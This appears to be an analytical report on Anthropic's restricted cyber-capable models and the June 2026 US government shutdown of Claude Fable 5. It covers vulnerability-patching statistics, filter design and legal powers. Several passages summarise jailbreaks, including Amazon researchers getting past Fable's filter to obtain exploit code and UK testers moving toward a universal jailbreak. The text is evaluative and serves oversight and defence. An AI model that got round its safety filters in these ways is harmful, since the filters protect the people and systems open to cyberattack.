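On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, which was more precise than the April forecast.

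### Two versions of one model

On 9 June, Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that passed requests on some dangerous topics to an older model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on the other version, Claude Mythos 5, and released it to the Glasswing partners. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspended both versions later that month in response to a US government order, and has since restored access.

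Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic had gone in under three months from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. On 2 June the company said it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release, and a week later, on 9 June, it said it had them. Both statements could have been honest if the company was close to finishing its tests on 2 June. But Anthropic's condition for release, safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, included no numerical threshold, so outsiders could not tell when the model met it.

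Anthropic justified the release by the quality of its filters. Repairs would have been a weak justification, because two days earlier Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and only 97 fixed. The release also came before the 90-day disclosure period had ended for any flaw reported on or after 7 April. Nine weeks was far too short if the plan was to keep such models private until defenders had fixed most of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

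After 9 June, the public could use most of the model's abilities, but Fable 5's filters still limited its hacking skills to selected partners. The head start in cybersecurity therefore lasted until someone else offered similar skills without effective filters.

### How soon other developers caught up

CyberScoop reported that in May OpenAI and Microsoft both unveiled systems for finding vulnerabilities, but this does not show that either company had matched Mythos Preview. A better date for the arrival of a comparable closed model is 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. OpenAI rated it Critical for abilities close to those Anthropic had described in Mythos Preview five months earlier, though the two companies used different tests.

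Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, came out on 4 November. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The head start over people with unrestricted access to an open model was therefore about seven months, counted from the April announcement, or a little over eight, counted from the first internal use. The head start could have been longer if Kimi is worse at finding new flaws than at attacking simulated networks.

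Anthropic's June forecast was about right, and if anything slightly slow. Two other developers reached roughly this level within about five months, before the forecast's six-to-twelve-month period had begun. Two companies are not the "many" it predicted, but that period doesn't end until June 2027.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes its own count of the open-source flaws its models have found. By 2 November, two days before Kimi's release, Anthropic (2026) listed these totals:

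| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 6% in the June count. More than 80% of these patches came after Fable 5's launch.

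Human work held up the process at several points. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some are probably mistaken. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 confirmed findings. Some of the remaining 4,147 findings are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them. In October it started a service that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) again described human checking as the bottleneck.

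AI has not yet removed that bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without damaging the program. Many passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which could be worse than no patch if the maintainer then believes the flaw is gone.

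The best-known criticism comes from the security company VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them fixed since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, points out that Anthropic's own count of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report.

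The trend depends heavily on which count is used. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had recorded the company's total in September as 421. By that measure, maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in two months, not 15. Repairs were continuing, though still much more slowly than discovery.

Garrity also noted that duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug, so the increase mostly reflects Anthropic recording the same bugs more than once. Garrity's better evidence is that maintainers patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. In another case, VulnCheck found that the security company AISLE had discovered a flaw in the encryption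 software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

His criticism of the severity ratings is also strong. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, though, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers may know that an attacker cannot reach the faulty code in practice, which an outside contractor can easily miss.

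Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports of possible vulnerabilities from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and it has been examined unusually closely, so its results probably understate what the model finds elsewhere.

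KIberblick notes that all these counts leave out the partners' repairs to their own products. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix a flaw without recording the fix in Anthropic's ledger or telling anyone else. The public record therefore covers the part of the programme where repairs were likely to be slowest, and it cannot show what share of the partners' 10,000 flaws remains unfixed.

### Flaws that attackers used

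The number of vulnerabilities published in a year more than doubled in 2026. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 in the standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442, or about 0.5% of the total.

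Attackers used few of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the share with evidence of exploitation as 1.4% in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was still about 1.4% in November. There was evidence of exploitation for 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI (1.3%), and for 2 of the 442 credited to Anthropic, compared with about six at the general rate.

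However, the number of attacks can rise even when only a small share of flaws is exploited. Researchers at the network company Cisco found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37% (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third, but organisations still had more exploited flaws to defend against. CyberScoop reported that attackers were also using flaws much sooner after publication. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

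None of this shows that models like Mythos caused the increase. Recorded Future (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, most attacks that used AI added it to existing methods and did not run on their own. Glasswing began only in April, so those six months are a poor guide to later months.

### Did the restriction buy useful time?

The evidence that holding the model back helped comes mostly from the partners' repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached Firefox users before any open model could match Mythos Preview. Microsoft published fixes for about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and attackers had already used only four of the flaws fixed in September and October. Some of that increase must come from Microsoft's own bug-hunting system rather than Mythos. Even so, large companies with paid security teams evidently could use a few months to repair a great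 many flaws. The public also lost fairly little, because it waited only nine weeks for most of the new abilities and had other Claude models in the meantime.

VulnCheck argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and Garrity has wondered whether the launch was partly marketing. The curl reports, the inflated severity ratings and the two exploited flaws all fit that view. So does Anthropic's report in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. If weaker models can find and repair so many flaws, withholding the best one may have mattered less than Anthropic suggested.

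But the exploitation figures are weak evidence about the original forecast. They cover the 442 flaws that Anthropic gave to defenders, so they show how useful those particular flaws were to attackers once public. The forecast was about what attackers would do with the model itself, and attackers had no unfiltered access to it during these months. For much the same reason, the figures don't show that the restriction prevented a wave of attacks.

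The evidence that people used the time poorly is stronger, at least for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. Yet its total of possible flaws rose from 23,019 then to 37,966 in November, of which outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. The free use of the model that Anthropic had promised was worth up to 25 times what it gave to open-source security groups. Partners could use those credits to write patches, but volunteers also needed people to check reports and test repairs. When Kimi's weights came out, more than 4,000 of the flaws reported to maintainers were still unpatched. Even if half of those reports were mistaken or trivial, about 2,000 real flaws remained for attackers with a capable open model to find.

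Both readings can therefore be partly right. The restriction gave well-staffed companies a head start that they seem to have used, while many open-source projects got a long list of problems and too little help fixing them. The danger from unrestricted access could have been serious in either case. The seven-month delay would have been considerably more useful if Anthropic and its partners had put more of their effort into repairs from the start.

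### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google, one of the original Glasswing partners, limited its own model Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. This restriction could do less for cybersecurity than Anthropic's had in April, because GPT-6 Astra had been on general release for almost four weeks and an open model comparable to Mythos 5 would be released five weeks later. Keeping Argon from attackers would prevent much of the harm only if Argon was clearly more capable than those models, or if GPT-6 Astra's safeguards worked and Argon's would not. The case for restriction could be quite different for a danger in which Argon had no close rival.

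Anthropic was widening access at about the same time. On 6 October it opened an expanded three-tier programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer filters. The Glasswing partners moved into the tier for specialised access.

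## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government forced the company to withdraw it. Officials feared that people would bypass the model's filters and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic had chosen to hold back Mythos Preview, but it wanted to keep Fable 5 on sale. The government had never before ordered limits on a frontier model, and it lifted these after 18 days.

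### From launch to shutdown and back

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past one of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

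The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

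Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could vet the organisations on the list, which they could not do with the public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

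### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

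This matters because restricting a model prevents only the risk that the model adds. A letter to Anthropic could not withdraw Kimi K2.7, so if an attacker could get the same help from it, even a high probability of attack would not justify withdrawing Fable.

But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found. Officials also had to estimate what an attacker could achieve with the same technique against harder targets, where Fable's greater ability would make a difference. A few easy examples cannot on their own establish Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models.

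Results from the UK's AI Security Institute were more worrying. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that within hours of getting access to Fable, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task. The institute called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not answer the institute's finding. Anthropic had disclosed that finding in Fable's model card, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS.

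Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model was doing work that defenders need. Moussouris has experience judging such reports and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave her the copy, which means the company selected her as a reviewer.

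Anthropic also had a strong financial interest in finding the report harmless. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it was preparing to go public, and its newest product was offline. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, in his experience, AI companies generally listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

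Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. This makes Amazon's alarm more credible, though it does not show that the danger was severe. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Officials could easily have checked Anthropic's comparison, because the other models were already available.

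### The government's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

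The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, and officials judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

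None of these officials gave a probability of harm or said what an attacker could do with Fable but not with another model. The NSA may have had secret evidence, and publishing the details of a jailbreak can help attackers. But Anthropic later wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account, which comes only from Anthropic, is accurate, then CAISI, the centre Kessler named, rated Fable's original safeguards more highly than Sacks did. Strong safeguards can still be too weak for a very dangerous model, however.

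Officials also had other worries. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that one official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 Mythos partners that the administration had approved. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

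These worries call for different remedies. Anthropic could respond to a jailbreak by improving its filter, and to suspected Chinese access to Mythos by vetting its partners more strictly. Withdrawing Fable from the public would do little about access through Mythos partners. If government systems were unprepared, the remedy was a delay until they were ready. The government never published its forecast, so outsiders cannot tell how much each worry contributed to the order.

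### The new filter and the safety margin

Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable's filters. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests still go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it does not show how well the filter would stop others, and Anthropic expects people to find more techniques.

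The new filter also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin helps the filter catch more of the harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. A user who gets slightly past the filter usually receives an answer only to a request in the margin, which is probably harmless. Fable already had a wider margin at launch than any earlier Anthropic model.

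To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the others, so it lets through 50 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it misses 1% and blocks 3%, so it lets through 10 harmful requests and blocks about 300,000 harmless ones. The wider margin stops 40 more harmful requests a day but blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if one harmful request might lead to a serious attack and a blocked user still gets a decent answer from Opus 4.8.

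In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable's filters should block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as developing exploits. They also block many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can find, because these fall largely within the safety margin. They should allow benign work such as debugging. Anthropic argues that the reported jailbreaks reached only the margin. This defence is reasonable, but the company drew the boundary itself, and whether a search for flaws counts as low-risk depends on what rival models can do.

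Moussouris argued after Fable's return that overactive filters hold back defenders while attackers keep working. Such filters probably do hinder security staff a great deal, since their ordinary requests look most like attacks.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping to test them. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had given notice of Fable's launch several times without hearing an objection.

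Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes persuaded officials to lift the controls. The filter alone would be a puzzling reason. Blocking Amazon's technique changed little if it was as minor as Anthropic said, and if it was as dangerous as Sacks said, much of the danger would remain because the next jailbreak could be just as bad. The testing commitments or the government's own preparations may have mattered more. On 2 June, President Trump had given agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of their systems, and that period was almost over when Lutnick lifted the controls.

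### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Even experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
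| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

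Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone discover the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would also have had a capability gain of about zero. An official who thought the technique would work on harder targets would have disagreed at this first step. The scale would therefore not have settled the dispute in June, though both sides would have known from it which test to run. As with other relative measures, the same jailbreak also scores lower as public models improve, even if attackers can do more damage than before.

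CNAS proposes four similar criteria, including whether a jailbreak works only for single answers or also for long tasks by agents. That criterion would have reflected the UK institute's progress from single answers to long tasks. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response to match the danger, ranging from asking for a fix to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. This process has a clear advantage over letting a developer grade jailbreaks of its own product.

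### What the reversal did not restore

The public regained access to Fable on 1 July, but nobody could recover the work lost in the meantime, some of which was defensive. CNAS and others thought the government's lack of a process had done serious harm. Mythos partners outside the United States had to wait longer, because on 30 June Anthropic was still arranging with the government to restore their access. Customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout, which limited the damage.

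Switching was still a burden for businesses that had built Fable into their products. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every tool that might call the models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. It also told them to check which foreign employees or contractors could reach the models indirectly, and to prepare for similar controls on other companies' systems. A business that followed this advice still had work to do after Fable came back.

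Foreign customers also had a new reason to doubt American suppliers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden withdrawal showed the government no longer cared about its strategy for exporting AI. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, wrote that the shutdown had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Lifting the controls could not fully restore customers' trust, because a foreign bank choosing a model still has to consider the risk of another shutdown and might prefer an open model that nobody can switch off.

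The precedent set by the order also remains. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). In his letter of the same day, Lutnick wrote that he could adjust the controls on Anthropic if circumstances changed. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

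A precedent like this can also do some good, because it gives developers a stronger reason to respond quickly when someone reports a jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But the precedent also gives developers a reason to please officials in matters unrelated to safety.

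### The legal powers

Lutnick's letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS send a company a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get an item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but never as broadly as in this case.

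Using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export, since users never get the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version.

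The letter's restrictions were also poorly matched to the danger. The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign national, including people from allied countries, and did not restrict Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a criminal with a US passport could have kept using Fable while a French hospital's security team could not. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreigners could also exclude some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

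Legal experts disagreed about whether the order would survive in court. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, partly because a model's most dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts often decline to rule on orders that are no longer in force, so a government can use a doubtful emergency power and end the restriction before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

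The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a different route. It directs agencies to develop secret tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order says its provisions on frontier models do not authorise compulsory licensing, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of them ten days later. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway, which puts pressure on them to take part in the voluntary framework.

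Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026, too late for the Fable dispute. The table compares the three routes.

| | US export-control letter | US executive order of 2 June | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
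| Effect on a release | Immediate licence requirement | Voluntary testing before release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Evidence | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Secret tests of hacking ability | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Notice | None required | Developer chooses to take part | Normally at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases |
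| Reasons | Letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Exact grounds |
| Appeal | Within Commerce, with limited review by courts | Creates no right to sue | EU courts |

Anthropic had a poor chance of a quick appeal in the United States. Appeals within Commerce normally go to the under secretary who heads BIS. That was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. The Export Control Reform Act also excludes the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision in court. A company mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so it may have no way to contest weak technical evidence.

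### Emergency powers or a statutory process

The best argument for emergency powers is speed. Someone can publish a jailbreak in minutes, and waiting ten working days for a developer's response could give attackers two weeks with the model. Officials may also have evidence that they cannot disclose in an open hearing. A government can reverse the shutdown of a hosted model, but the victims of an attack may never recover their losses. The administration also says it tried persuasion first. A senior official told Politico, according to IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of talks.

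Supporters of a statutory process mostly accept that governments need the power to stop a release. Anthropic said so in its statement on the day of the order, but wanted the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessment and protections against political favouritism.

Favouritism was a realistic concern. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Another possible explanation was innocent. An official told Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without a published standard, so publishing a standard would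 also have protected the government from suspicion.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for such a standard in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead Commerce to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice requirements for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler said in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. He added that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

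Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the country lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. The remedy matters as much as the procedure here, because a government with the power to order a temporary filter or identity checks could have reduced the danger while letting most customers keep their access.

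A statutory process can be fast. Under the EU rules, the Commission can act before hearing from a developer if the matter is urgent, but it must then hear from the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter that Friday evening. He would also have had to give Anthropic the exact grounds in writing, and officials would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws.

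## How can a forecast be checked if the restriction prevents the harm?

For 18 days in June 2026, the government's order kept every customer from using Claude Fable 5, so no attacker could misuse it. The lack of misuse in that period doesn't show whether the order prevented attacks, because there would have been none whether the model was as dangerous as officials feared or as harmless as Anthropic believed.

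Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance each year of leading to a serious attack if its developer releases it and a 0.1% chance if the developer withholds it, while a safe model has a 0.1% chance either way. If the developer withholds the model, the probability of a year without an attack is 99.9% whether the model is dangerous or safe, so even ten such years would not be evidence for either view. If the developer released it, ten years without an attack would favour the view that it is safe by about 2.8 to 1.

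Regulators therefore see when a model they allowed does harm, but never find out whether a model they stopped would have been harmless. A regulator who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter, whether or not the forecasts justify it.

### How researchers studied bail decisions

American judges face the same gap in their evidence when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They have to predict, among other things, whether the defendant will return to court. If a judge jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have returned. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the difficulty that name because the judges' decisions select which defendants have a "label", the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns from.

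A researcher can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as whether any relatives came to the hearing, and jailed the riskier of two people whose files look the same.

Lakkaraju and colleagues worked around this problem by comparing judges. Many courts assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their technique, contraction, as a heuristic for comparing an algorithm with the judges.

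Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss it. The researcher knows what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released, and has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to jail. If eight of those ten missed court, only ten of the remaining 80 did. This brings the total jailed to 20, the same as under the strict judge, but with ten missed court dates instead of 14. The researcher can make this comparison without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done if released.

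Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to records of about 758,000 New York City defendants in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more missed appearances. These results are less certain than the 56%, which the researchers could count directly, because the simulations needed assumptions about people whom judges had jailed.

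Contraction uses a lenient judge's cases to test stricter rules. It cannot test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge's, because it provides no evidence about defendants whom even that judge would have jailed.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the method fails for decisions about whole models. New York had hundreds of thousands of defendants, while the world gets perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, but each AI company judges its own model and may be cautious because that model is more capable. Missed court dates are common and are recorded within months, whereas catastrophes are rare and investigators may never trace one to a model. Releases also affect one another, since one open model lowers the marginal risk of every similar later model, while freeing one defendant hardly changes whether another appears in court.

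The method suits filters much better, because a filter makes millions of small decisions a day. A developer could reproduce the difference between strict and lenient judges by giving a randomly chosen set of accounts a slightly looser filter, then investigating how much of the extra activity this allowed was malicious. It would have to limit the experiment to borderline requests, where a mistake does little damage. For Fable 5, these would be requests in the safety margin.

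Security professionals in Anthropic's partner tiers work with fewer filters than the public, so Anthropic could run the public filter over their past requests and count how much legitimate work it would have stopped. It could not test the effect of loosening the public filter in the same way, because the public's logs do not show what people would have done with a looser one.

People also change their behaviour in response to a restriction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge usually sets bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't, so who stays in jail depends on poverty as well as risk. Having money at stake may also make a defendant more likely to return to court. Similarly, when a filter blocks a request, some users give up, some rephrase it, and some move to another model.

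Another approach assumes a missing outcome would have been bad when several decision-makers consistently refuse similar cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held back models in 2026, but their agreement is weak evidence of danger. The companies run similar tests and read one another's reports, so they could all be making the same mistake.

### Checks that survive a restriction

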